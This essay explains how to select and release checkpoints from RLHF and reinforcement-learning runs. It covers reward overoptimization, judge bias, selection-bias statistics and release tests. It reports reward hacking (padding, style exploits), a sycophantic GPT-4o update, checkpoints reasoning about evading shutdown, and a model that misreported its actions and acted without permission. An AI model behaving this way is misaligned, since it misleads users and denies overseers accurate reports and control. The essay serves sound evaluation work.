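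The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. At the largest of these sizes, they averaged 71.4% on TL;DR summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about responses that one of them had picked as best. Reward models from other pretraining seeds scored these responses clearly lower than reward models from the same seed did. When two models from different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. PPO training increased the disagreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

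Two reward models with similar validation accuracy may therefore disagree about a late checkpoint. A second reward model with a different pretrained base is also a sensible choice. The two preference models in the Anthropic test that Lambert describes had base models trained on the same text, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such a test may understate reward hacking.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) evaluates its PPO models on 1,000 held-out prompts, using a different reward model whose training data overlaps only slightly with that of the ones used in PPO. A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then compares just two final checkpoints. The paper uses this procedure to report results, but using a reward model for many checkpoints and a large judge for a few would also suit checkpoint selection, since scoring them all with a reward model takes less work than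 having the judge compare them all.

### How far ensembles help

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose three models score a padded answer at 3.0, 2.5 and −1.0. The average is 1.5. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score, −1.0, so the answer scores low even if only one model penalises the padding. Uncertainty weighting subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores from the average, which gives about −0.1 with a multiplier of 0.5.

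None of these methods helps if all three models share the mistake and score the answer at 3.0, 2.5 and 2.6. Its worst-case score is then 2.5, which is higher than the worst-case score of 1.9 for a good answer scored at 2.0, 2.2 and 1.9.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained policies against ensembles of five reward models and measured their quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In PPO, both worst-case scoring and uncertainty weighting reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of quality. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

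Eisenstein and colleagues found more serious limits to ensembles. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, and best when their members had different pretraining seeds, but some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake. Policies trained for factual summaries made them too short, those trained for summary quality made them too long, and the assistant models overused stock formats.

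The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and to define quality. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random in some runs, but random errors don't favour any particular style. Human preferences can contain systematic biases, which every reward model trained on them can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for summary quality and helpfulness, so their results are the better guide to an ordinary alignment run.

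A comparison without a gold model also suggests a modest benefit. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), an ordinary PPO policy won 50.8% of comparisons against its starting model after 79 steps, but only 46.8% after 158. Against the step 79 PPO checkpoint, a policy trained on the worst-case score won 52.8% of comparisons after 79 steps and 50.6% after 158. These differences are small enough that noise could explain much of them.

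All of these experiments trained policies against ensembles. The ensemble's score is therefore the training signal and has the same weakness as a single reward model's score. A developer could instead use the extra reward models only to compare checkpoints.

Raw scores from different reward models are not directly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry loss allows each model's scores for all responses to a prompt to be shifted by a different constant. The lowest of several raw scores may therefore come from the model with the lowest constant. Subtracting each model's score for the baseline's response to the same prompt removes the constant before the scores are combined.

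### Judges that labelled the training data

A judge whose labels train a separate reward model can still detect that reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues' gold model did this, but it was correct by definition in that experiment. A real judge passes its own biases into the labels, then gives higher scores to checkpoints that have learned them.

On-policy DPO makes the problem worse because the policy learns directly from the judge's verdicts. In runs by Oh and colleagues, benchmark scores fell despite win rates above 90% from a weak judge. With a stronger reward model as judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter model won only about 50 to 60% of comparisons. An unusually high win rate from the judge that labelled the data is therefore a reason to examine a checkpoint more closely.

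The conflict can remain even with a better judge. Using GPT-5-mini as judge, Oh and colleagues compared choosing harmlessness training pairs at random with choosing them by uncertainty. Random choice gave higher win rates, but choosing by uncertainty gave better benchmark results for every model tested. Selecting by win rate alone would therefore have favoured the models with weaker benchmark results.

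A different judge may still be related to the model that supplied the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on data from a related language model, where the two are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. If one version of GPT supplied the preference labels, a newer version is questionable as an independent judge. All checkpoints from one run have the same data source, so a constant bias would cancel when they are compared, but the bias would not cancel if later checkpoints had picked up more of the related model's style.

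### People and checkable outcomes

Human evaluation can share errors with training too. If the labelers who supplied the preferences also compare the checkpoints, their tastes influence both the training and the choice of checkpoint. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also collected judgements from labelers who had produced no training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers, so the improvement did not only reflect the training labelers' tastes. However, both groups came from the same hiring vendors and may have shared views that many users would not hold.

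Selection depends much less on taste when outcomes can be checked. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) trains agents to complete tasks in a computer terminal and selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks. It applies the same rule to the methods it compares against, so a method that gets worse late in training can still be represented by an earlier checkpoint. Selection may then use the same measure as training, which does little harm if the check is accurate. If the tests don't cover something important, such as excessive use of computing resources, the policy can exploit the gap, and selection based on those tests won't detect it.

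A check on part of the task can still expose a misleading judge. Wahi describes a production system for finding defects in which an automatic procedure revised the prompt, not the model's weights. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

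## Noise between checkpoints and the bias of picking the best score

Even when the metric has no flaw for training to exploit, the highest score among many checkpoints is too high on average. Each score includes some noise, and the highest is usually one that noise raised. The checkpoint with the highest score may therefore not be the best one.

### How large the bias is

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors of 3.8 points, the standard error of a win rate from 160 prompts in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The highest score will exceed the true win rate by about 5.8 points on average. If every checkpoint truly wins 60% of comparisons, the highest score will typically be about 66%.

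The calculation is easiest with two checkpoints. The higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap averages $1.13\sigma$, so the higher score is $0.56\sigma$ too high. With $n$ checkpoints of true quality $\mu$, the expected highest score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

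where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

| Checkpoints compared | $c_n$ | Bias with errors of 3.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 9.5 points |

The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints. Most of it is already present with ten, so saving fewer checkpoints does little to reduce it. Using four times as many prompts halves the bias in every row.

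### Shared prompts make the bias smaller

The errors are independent only if each checkpoint answers different prompts. When they all answer the same prompts, an easy set can't favour one checkpoint over another, so only the error specific to each checkpoint contributes to the selection bias. This error is about $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts and $d$ is again the share of prompts on which two checkpoints get different results. With 160 prompts and a $d$ of 10%, this error is 1.8 points, and the bias from choosing among ten checkpoints falls from 5.8 points to 2.7.

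In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with automatically checked answers to train vision-language models on one maths problem at a time. In one experiment, they retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on a problem it had partly forgotten and scored eight checkpoints, 25 steps apart, on the same 192 problems. The scores ranged from 71.9% to 76.0%.

Each of these scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, but the standard deviation between the eight is only 1.3 points, so most of the error must be common to all of them. The highest score is 1.8 points above their average, which is what the formula predicts for eight equally good checkpoints if the errors specific to each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The checkpoint at step 75 scored highest, but these scores don't show that it was better than the others.

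### An inflated score and a wrong choice

An inflated score and a wrong choice of checkpoint need different remedies. If all the checkpoints are equally good, the choice doesn't matter, but the reported score is still inflated. If one checkpoint is far ahead, the developer will almost certainly pick it, and its score will be nearly unbiased.

Most runs are somewhere in between. Suppose the true quality of ten checkpoints has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the error specific to each score also has a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 4.4 points above the average checkpoint. The checkpoint with that score will really be about 2.2 points above average, whereas the best of the ten will be about 3.1 above. Selection is clearly worthwhile, since it beats a random choice by 2.2 points, but half of the apparent gain comes from error in the scores.

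| Remedy | Effect on the inflated score | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh test set, used once | Removes the bias | None, because the choice is already fixed |
| A second round on a shortlist, with new prompts | Reduces the bias | Makes a good choice more likely |
| Averaging each score with those of neighbouring steps | Reduces the bias | Helps if quality changes slowly |
| A training step fixed in advance | Removes the bias | May leave a better checkpoint unused |

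A second round reduces the bias because fewer checkpoints are compared and each can be tested on more prompts. With three equally good finalists and 640 new prompts, the independent error is 1.9 points and the bias is 1.6, down from 5.8 in the first round. The developer should rank the finalists by their new scores alone, since the old scores include the luck that put them on the shortlist. The winner's second-round score is still slightly inflated, so any published score should come from a third set of prompts.

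Smoothing uses the scores a developer already has. Averaging three neighbouring scores reduces independent noise by a factor of about 1.7, but the real reduction is smaller because neighbouring checkpoints often make the same lucky guesses. In the eight-checkpoint example, the highest three-step average is 75.0%, centred on step 50, and step 75 no longer leads. However, smoothing can flatten a real but short peak. It is also risky near a collapse, because a good score on one side can offset a bad one on the other.

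Fixing a selection rule before the run prevents the bias that comes from trying several rules and keeping the one with the best result. It doesn't remove the bias of picking the best score. If the rule is to release the checkpoint with the highest score, that score still has the full bias, because the rule tends to select checkpoints whose scores were raised by noise. The score is unbiased if the developer instead commits in advance to a particular checkpoint, such as step 1,000.

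### Peak scores compared with a fixed step

There are few measurements of these effects in PPO, DPO or KTO runs. The best recent ones come from related reinforcement learning, mostly from runs whose answers are checked automatically.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tests belief-shift branching, a way to decide where in a solution the policy should try alternative continuations. The researchers trained three models in two domains (maths and code) with four ways of choosing the branching point, for 24 runs. They evaluated each run every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average over three benchmarks. They then recomputed all 24 results under two other rules for choosing the checkpoint.

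Picking each benchmark's own best checkpoint added 0.52 points to the average. This rule can never lower the average, because the mean of the three best scores is at least as high as the best mean at any single checkpoint. The three scores can also come from different checkpoints, in which case they describe the training run rather than a model that a developer could release.

The gains from using peak checkpoints instead of a fixed step, mentioned at the start, were more than three times as large. They reflect both luck and real changes in quality during training, and the two can't be separated because the same benchmarks were used to select the checkpoints and to report their scores. Some baselines also had more chances to score well by luck. On maths with the OLMo model, for example, one baseline ran for 460 steps and had 23 evaluations, while the leading new method ran for 340 steps and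 had 17.

A belief-shift method had the best maths average on all three models under every selection rule, but smaller differences depended on the rule. On OLMo maths, one belief-shift method led the other by 23.3 to 22.2 when each was scored at its peak, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed step. On code with the Qwen model, the four methods were within 0.8 points of each other, and the leader changed with the rule. Comparing training recipes under several rules is a useful test, because if their order depends on the rule, the experiment hasn't shown which is better.

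A developer who wants to retest the best-scoring checkpoints in a second round needs to save the weights at every step that might win the first. The study's OLMo and Nemotron maths runs saved no checkpoints, and their results come from the validation logs, so nobody can retest those winners on new problems. The Qwen maths runs saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, but their winners were picked from scores taken every 20 steps, and one was at step 620.

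### When the validation peak is not the best checkpoint

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for several tasks, including ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They ran three methods for 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model: GRPO, RLOO (which compares each attempt with the average of the others) and GiGPO (which also compares individual actions). For each method, they took the checkpoint with the best validation score during training and the final checkpoint, and measured the success of both on 128 unseen games:

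| Method | Validation peak | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.4% (step 460) | 81.1% |
| RLOO | 85.9% (step 460) | 87.6% |
| GiGPO | 98.1% (step 470) | 97.0% |

For RLOO, the final checkpoint scored 1.7 points higher than the one chosen by validation score. Sampling noise alone could cause such a mistake. The RLOO results are averages over 16 attempts at each game, with standard errors of 0.4 points, so the score from a single pass through the games would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. If validation used a single pass, as it did in the runs with a smaller model, it would rank these two checkpoints in the wrong order about 23% of the time.

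The table still doesn't justify always taking the last checkpoint. The validation peak was better for two of the three methods, by 6.3 points in the case of GRPO. In a separate set of maths runs, Chen and colleagues saw one method peak at 62.9% at step 15 and finish at 35.0% at step 78. Picking the checkpoint with the best validation score protects against such large declines, even when it can't reliably separate checkpoints that differ by a point or two.

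The selection rule also changed which method looked better. RLOO led GRPO by 6.5 points at the final step but trailed it by 1.5 at the validation peaks. Each method had only one training run, and the standard errors measure only the variation across repeated attempts at the same 128 games, so another seed or another set of games could change the order again.

Picking the best of several scores can also exaggerate the gain from a training method. Chen and colleagues tested AEPO, an existing method, with and without their new reward on two years of problems from AIME, a maths competition. They evaluated three checkpoints of each version. The best score was 67.5% with the reward and 63.3% without, a gain of 4.2 points, but the averages were 63.6% and 61.7%, a gain of 1.9 points. They estimate the sampling variation of each score at about 5 points. If that is a standard deviation, the best of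 three equally good checkpoints would be expected to score about 4.2 points above their average, so chance alone could explain the 67.5%.

Their procedure for WebShop, a simulated shopping site, is a better example to follow. They screened checkpoints from several training runs with two passes through 256 tasks, gave the finalists up to twelve passes, and chose the one with the highest success rate. After making that choice, they scored the checkpoint and its starting model with twelve new random seeds. The larger model's success rate was 88.5%, compared with 84.3% for its starting model.

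New seeds remove the luck of sampling, but every round used the same 256 tasks. If the winner happened to suit those tasks, its final score still includes that advantage. A chat developer who generates new responses to the old selection prompts makes the same partial correction. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes both kinds of luck.

### Splitting one set of prompts

When new prompts are hard to get, a developer can split the existing ones at random, then use one half to choose a checkpoint and the other to score it. Repeating this over many splits and averaging the scores makes the estimate less dependent on any one split.

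Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used this method on supervised runs in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They trained adapters, small sets of added weights that make a fine-tuned model describe a behaviour it has learned but doesn't normally mention. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps up to step 200 and evaluated them on 100 prompts. Over 200 random splits, the average score on the held-out halves was within 0.3 percentage points of the reported score in every setting, so they concluded that selection had not inflated their results.

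This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Selection used one response per prompt, but the reported score counts a prompt as a success if any of five responses describes the behaviour correctly. Kutsyk and Zieliński appear to have computed the five-response score only for the checkpoint they reported, and averaged it over the held-out halves. One checkpoint's average score over many random halves must be close to its score on the whole set, whether or not chance raised that score. For a score of 66% and 200 splits, the two typically differ by about 0.3 points, the same as the reported difference.

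A proper test picks the best checkpoint on one part of each split and scores it on the other part. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the supervised study described at the start, did this and found that almost all of the apparent benefit of choosing a checkpoint was luck.

Repeated splits also show how stable a choice is. In one of the self-report settings, step 125 won 156 of 200 splits. When a checkpoint wins most splits, its lead doesn't depend on a few prompts. If five checkpoints each win about a fifth of the splits, the developer should treat them as tied and choose on other grounds, such as lower KL or shorter responses.

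### Benchmarks used both to select and to report

Published papers often select checkpoints and report results on the same benchmark, usually because a well-known benchmark is the most convenient validation set. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), for example, used MT-Bench for both. MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn conversations, so small differences between checkpoints are mostly noise, and the best score is likely to be inflated. Results on benchmarks not used for selection don't have this bias.

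Selection causes less bias when only some of the reported problems were used to choose the checkpoint. Cui and colleagues selected checkpoints on 96 problems from MATH500 and 96 from We-Math, then reported scores on both full benchmarks. The selection problems make up 19% of MATH500 and 5.5% of We-Math. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap may cause a small optimistic bias, and they also evaluated the models with those problems removed.

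Each training stage produced 14 checkpoints. If their specific errors were 1.3 points, as in the retraining experiment, the best of 14 equally good checkpoints would score about 2.2 points too high on the selection problems. This bias would add about 0.4 points to the MATH500 score and 0.1 to We-Math. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on the two benchmarks rose by 1.45 points, so the overlap would explain about a fifth of the gain. The share could be somewhat larger, because the same 192 problems were used to choose the checkpoint in each of three successive stages.

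The published scores can also be used to check whether the overlap raised the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint's scores. The checkpoint solved 434 of the 500 MATH500 problems, matching the reported 86.8%, and 83 of the 96 used for selection. Excluding those 96, it solved 351 of 404, or 86.9%. The same subtraction for We-Math gives 73.7%, compared with a reported 73.5%. The overlap therefore didn't raise the final scores. It might still have raised the gain over the starting model if the 192 problems are harder than average, but checking that would require the starting model's score on them.

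A score free of selection bias can still be noisy. AIME 2025 was not part of the selection set, and the same checkpoint improved on it by 3.3 points. But this benchmark has 30 problems, so the model solved only one more than before. That one problem accounts for 0.8 of the 1.8 points the model gained on average over four benchmarks.

### Averaging weights instead of choosing

When several late checkpoints are too close to separate, a developer can average their weights and release the result:

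$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

Each $\theta_i$ contains all the weights of one checkpoint. The average is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run than any of the originals, whereas an ensemble has to run every member.

Averaging checkpoints can help because each update depends on a small random batch, which makes the weights wander around a good solution. If the deviations of $k$ checkpoints are independent, their average has $1/k$ of the squared distance from that solution and, where the loss is roughly quadratic, $1/k$ of the excess loss. Checkpoints a few steps apart share most of their deviation, so the gain is smaller, and spacing them out helps. The method works only for models with a common starting point. Two models trained separately from scratch can store the same ability in different weights, and averaging them usually destroys it.

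Meta's Llama team averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or hyperparameters at the reward model, SFT and DPO stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this step but doesn't report how much it improved the models.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) give more evidence in *WARP*, which uses averaging in three ways during reinforcement learning. They keep a moving average of the policy's weights and measure the KL penalty from it, merge policies from separate runs, and then move the merged weights partway back towards the starting model. With Google's Gemma 7B, the merged policies achieved a higher reward at the same KL than the individual policies. That reward came from the reward model that training had optimised against, so the comparisons with other open models are more independent evidence, and the final policies did well in those too.

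Neither project tested the case most relevant here, averaging the late checkpoints of one PPO, DPO or KTO run and comparing the result with the best of them. The method is promising mainly because it is easy to try. A developer can decide in advance to average, say, the last five healthy checkpoints, which avoids picking one that scored well by chance. The averaged model is new, so it needs its own stability checks and a win rate measured on prompts that weren't used to select any of the originals. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the checkpoints share, so if all five have learned to pad their answers, the averaged model will too.

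## From a shortlist to a released model

Choosing the best checkpoint from a run and deciding whether to release it are separate decisions. A ranking always puts some checkpoint first, even if none is fit for use. The top checkpoint therefore also has to meet fixed minimum standards, including standards for skills and behaviour that a win rate on ordinary prompts barely measures.

### A worked PPO run

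Suppose a developer trains a chat model with PPO for 1,200 steps and saves a checkpoint every 200 steps. For each checkpoint, the developer samples eight responses to each of 100 prompts and measures the spread of reward within each prompt. Then, for each of 500 held-out prompts, a judge unrelated to the reward model compares one response from the checkpoint with the SFT model's response. All the numbers here are invented.

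| Step | Proxy reward | Reward spread | Win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 55% |
| 400 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 600 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 800 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 61% |
| 1,200 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 57% |

Choosing by proxy reward would select step 1,200, which has the second-lowest win rate.

Before the run, the developer decided to exclude any checkpoint whose reward spread was less than 60% of the average spread at the first two checkpoints. That average is 0.95, so the limit of 0.57 excludes steps 1,000 and 1,200. Reading the samples confirms mode collapse. At step 1,000, most of the eight responses to a prompt have the same opening and structure, and at step 1,200 they are nearly identical.

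The win rate alone would not have excluded step 1,000, because that checkpoint is only 2 points behind step 600 and comparing one response per prompt can't reveal a lack of variety.

Steps 600 and 800 are 1 point, or five prompts, apart. In the saved verdicts, their results differ on 75 prompts, of which step 800 won 40 and step 600 won 35. Two equally good checkpoints would split 75 prompts at least this unevenly about 64% of the time. Reliably detecting a true 1-point difference would take nearly 12,000 prompts. Step 400 is 3 points behind step 600, which could also be chance, so the developer keeps it in case steps 600 and 800 both fail later tests.

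Next, the judge compares steps 600 and 800 directly on 1,000 new prompts. Step 800 wins 51% of the comparisons, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 54%. This is still a tie, but it shows that any advantage of step 800 is small, so the developer can reasonably decide on other grounds.

The developer therefore measures KL divergence and runs three 1,000-item regression tests, which check whether training has made the model worse at something.

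| Measure | SFT model | Step 600 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the SFT model (nats) | 0 | 14 | 22 |
| Maths problems solved | 62.0% | 61.5% | 57.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Users' false claims endorsed | 15.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |

The developer had decided in advance that a checkpoint passes only if the 95% interval rules out a decline of more than 4 points on any test. If two models get different results on 12% of the items, the margin of error is about 2.1 points. Step 600 passes, since its maths score has probably fallen by no more than 2.6 points and its endorsement of false claims has probably risen by no more than 3.1 points. Step 800 fails on both tests. Its higher KL also counts against it, but only as a tie-breaker.

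With 100 items per test, the margin would be 6.8 points, and even step 600 could not have passed. The developer could still have reported "no significant regression", but so small a test can miss a serious decline.

The developer then measures step 600's win rate on a third set of prompts, because the 63% comes from the prompts used to pick the shortlist. The current model should answer the same prompts. If the current model wins 66% of its comparisons with the SFT model and step 600 wins only 62%, switching would probably make responses worse, and the developer should release nothing from this run.

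### GitHub Copilot's 19-case test

Microsoft used a similar series of tests for the models that suggest code edits in GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe two models in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. The first predicts edits near the cursor and further away, and the second continues from the first and adds code completion. They trained both with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, so this evidence does not come from PPO, DPO or KTO itself. The reward was pass-or-fail and came from fixed rules and a language-model judge.

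The selection process had four stages:

1. They tested every 100th checkpoint on 19 cases based on failures from internal testing. Around promising checkpoints, they searched more finely, for example every 10 steps.
2. They ran the best candidates on four larger benchmarks.
3. Staff used the strongest candidates in their own work and took part in human evaluations.
4. The remaining candidates went into randomised trials with Copilot users.

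They released step 690 of one run, which passed all 19 cases, and step 590 of another, which passed 18. These were the highest scores in their runs, where scores ranged from 14 to 19. Every checkpoint they evaluated for the second model failed the same case, which involved duplicated code. They accepted this fault because internal testing suggested its impact was limited and the model was better at code completion.

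A test with 19 cases can't rank good checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints would each pass 90% of such cases in the long run, and their errors are independent. There is about a 95% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and about a 50% chance that at least one scores 14 or lower. The whole range of scores in the Copilot runs could therefore appear among equally good checkpoints.

The test is much better at excluding checkpoints with known faults. If a model consistently inserts code in the wrong place, a single case can reveal it. Gong and colleagues use the test mainly for this purpose and say that it doesn't estimate overall quality. Across nine candidates for the second model, the correlation between the test score and the amount of suggested code that users kept in a trial was only about 0.1. The candidates had already been screened, so their scores may have been too similar to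 show a stronger relationship.

User trials can miss faults too. An earlier candidate for the first model showed no statistically significant decline on any guardrail metric in its trial. Staff who kept using it then noticed that it sometimes wrote the right code but put it in the wrong place, and repeated the mistake across several edits. The team collected examples of the fault and trained the model further. They put 14 candidates into user trials before releasing the first model and 10 before releasing the second.

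The software around a model also affects whether it is fit for release. When the second model replaced the previous models, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions and kept 13.3% less of the suggested code 30 seconds after accepting it. In another trial, the same checkpoint ran with four changes to the editor. Users dismissed 10.1% fewer suggestions, and the decline in retained code was no longer significant.

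The improvement in dismissals is uncertain because it isn't significant after correction for the trial's 12 metrics. The trial also helped to select the system, which tends to inflate its results. More convincing evidence comes from comparing the same group of users with a different control group, which had the same checkpoint and lacked only one of the four changes, a feature that stops ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form. That feature alone cut dismissals by 22.4%. Final tests should therefore use the model with the software that users will have.

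### Paritok-4B's workload tests

The choice of step 2,000 for Paritok-4B, the context-compression model, relied even more on practical tests. *Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) compares the last five checkpoints of this supervised run on 100 held-out text segments. Their rates of agreement with the teacher model about which segments to delete ranged from 47% to 50%. Each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so this measure can't distinguish between the checkpoints.

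Shi and Chen acknowledge that steps 2,000 to 2,400 were almost equivalent on the metrics, so they chose to release step 2,000 mainly because of the workload tests. The tests were a sensible tie-breaker because they used live traffic from the system the model was built for, but four tests can reveal only a few kinds of failure.

Their other reason is weaker. On a diagnostic task, the final checkpoint compressed the most important text more than text one level below it, the opposite of what they intended. But the training examples showed the same pattern slightly, with a median compressed length of 38% of the original for the most important text and 41% for the next level. So the fault may have come from the data rather than the last few hundred steps of training.

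The deletion results also show why ranking checkpoints isn't enough to decide whether to release one. All five checkpoints agreed with the teacher less often than a rule that never deletes a segment, which would agree 59% of the time. Shi and Chen released the model anyway, because most of its benefit comes from shortening the segments it keeps, and keeping too much text wastes tokens but loses no information.

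A later test on 300 software problems partly supports that decision. With compressed context, a larger model solved 86.5% or 89.3% as many problems as it did with the full context, depending on the input format.

### Faults that barely change a win rate

Rare failures have little effect on an average. Suppose a checkpoint wins 60% of comparisons, except on the 1% of prompts that trigger a serious fault, where it always loses. Its overall win rate is 59.4%. In a set of 500 prompts, only about five would trigger the fault, and the checkpoint would lose about three more comparisons than it otherwise would, too few to distinguish from sampling noise.

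Some faults are common but hard for a judge to recognise. A developer can test for these separately:

| Fault | Why the win rate can miss it | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | The selection prompts may contain few maths problems or little text in other languages | Fixed benchmarks for each important skill |
| False refusals | A judge may approve of caution when a harmless request sounds dangerous | Harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process |
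| Flattery | A judge may prefer a warm, agreeable answer | The same question with and without a user's mistaken opinion |
| Deception about actions | A judge who reads only the final message can't tell whether the model did what it claims | A comparison of the model's claims with the record of its actions |

Refusal tests need harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Otherwise, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

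Targeted tests also need enough prompts. If a model shows no deception in 300 attempts, its true deception rate could still be about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for minor exaggerations, but not for false claims that the model has backed up a user's files.

A model's behaviour can change a lot during a run, so developers have to test the exact checkpoint they plan to release. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, an open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Each checkpoint responded to 76 tasks, and GPT-4o judged whether each response contained reasoning about goals such as evading shutdown, deceiving people or hiding unwanted behaviour.

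The share of such responses was 25% after SFT, 38% after DPO and 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, but only 12% at the final checkpoint. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, 13 tasks improved and 3 got worse, which is unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.02$ in a sign test). The rise after DPO is less certain, since 18 tasks got worse and 8 improved ($p \approx 0.08$).

The peak at step 200 is probably somewhat exaggerated, because it is the highest of 14 scores from the reinforcement learning stage. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at that step. Alparslan and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so if later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the limit could have cut off some of the behaviour.

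Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that earlier checkpoints are safer. In the worked example, lower KL was a reasonable tie-breaker, but it couldn't replace the behaviour tests. Someone who stopped the Olmo run early to limit drift might have released a model that scored worse on this benchmark than the final one.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a flattering model can pass several kinds of test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence before the launch:

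| Evidence | Result before launch | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour | No launch test specifically measured flattery |
| Trials with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The metrics didn't show whether users liked it because it flattered them |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off | Testers had no explicit instruction to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about tone and style |

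OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward, so the trials were less independent than they seemed. This is the same error as choosing a PPO checkpoint with the reward model it was trained on, except that here the scores came from people.

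OpenAI had also tested the changes separately, and several had each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that these changes may together have made the model more flattering. So a change that passes its own test still needs testing in the combined model.

When one expert doubts an update, testing for the suspected problem is better than automatically stopping the launch, since OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. For example, the developer could write 300 prompts in which a user states a false belief or proposes a reckless plan, then compare how often the new and current models endorse them. A rise from 15% to 24%, as at step 800 in the worked run, would stand out.

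OpenAI has since said it will add tests for flattery to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. Some problems will still appear only after release, so a developer needs to be able to restore the previous model quickly. In this case, the problem was clear to OpenAI two days after it finished rolling out the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

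### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

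Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help and had improved on "model laziness". A ranking based on completed tasks could have put it first. OpenAI instead applied a minimum standard for alignment, and better performance elsewhere couldn't make up for failing it.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the user's instructions and persisting when a task becomes difficult. Developers have to measure both, because a model that asks permission at every step or gives up at the first obstacle could get the best score if they measure only unauthorised actions, and they may favour a model that ignores its limits if they measure only completed tasks.

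A model that fails a release test can sometimes be trained further instead of discarded. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to use the same base for more reinforcement learning. Any checkpoint from that training would need the full set of release tests again, because fixing one behaviour can change another. At least some of the alignment tests should be new. If developers keep training until a checkpoint passes the same tests, that checkpoint may have passed by luck or by learning features specific to those tests, so the pass is weaker evidence that the model is safe to release.
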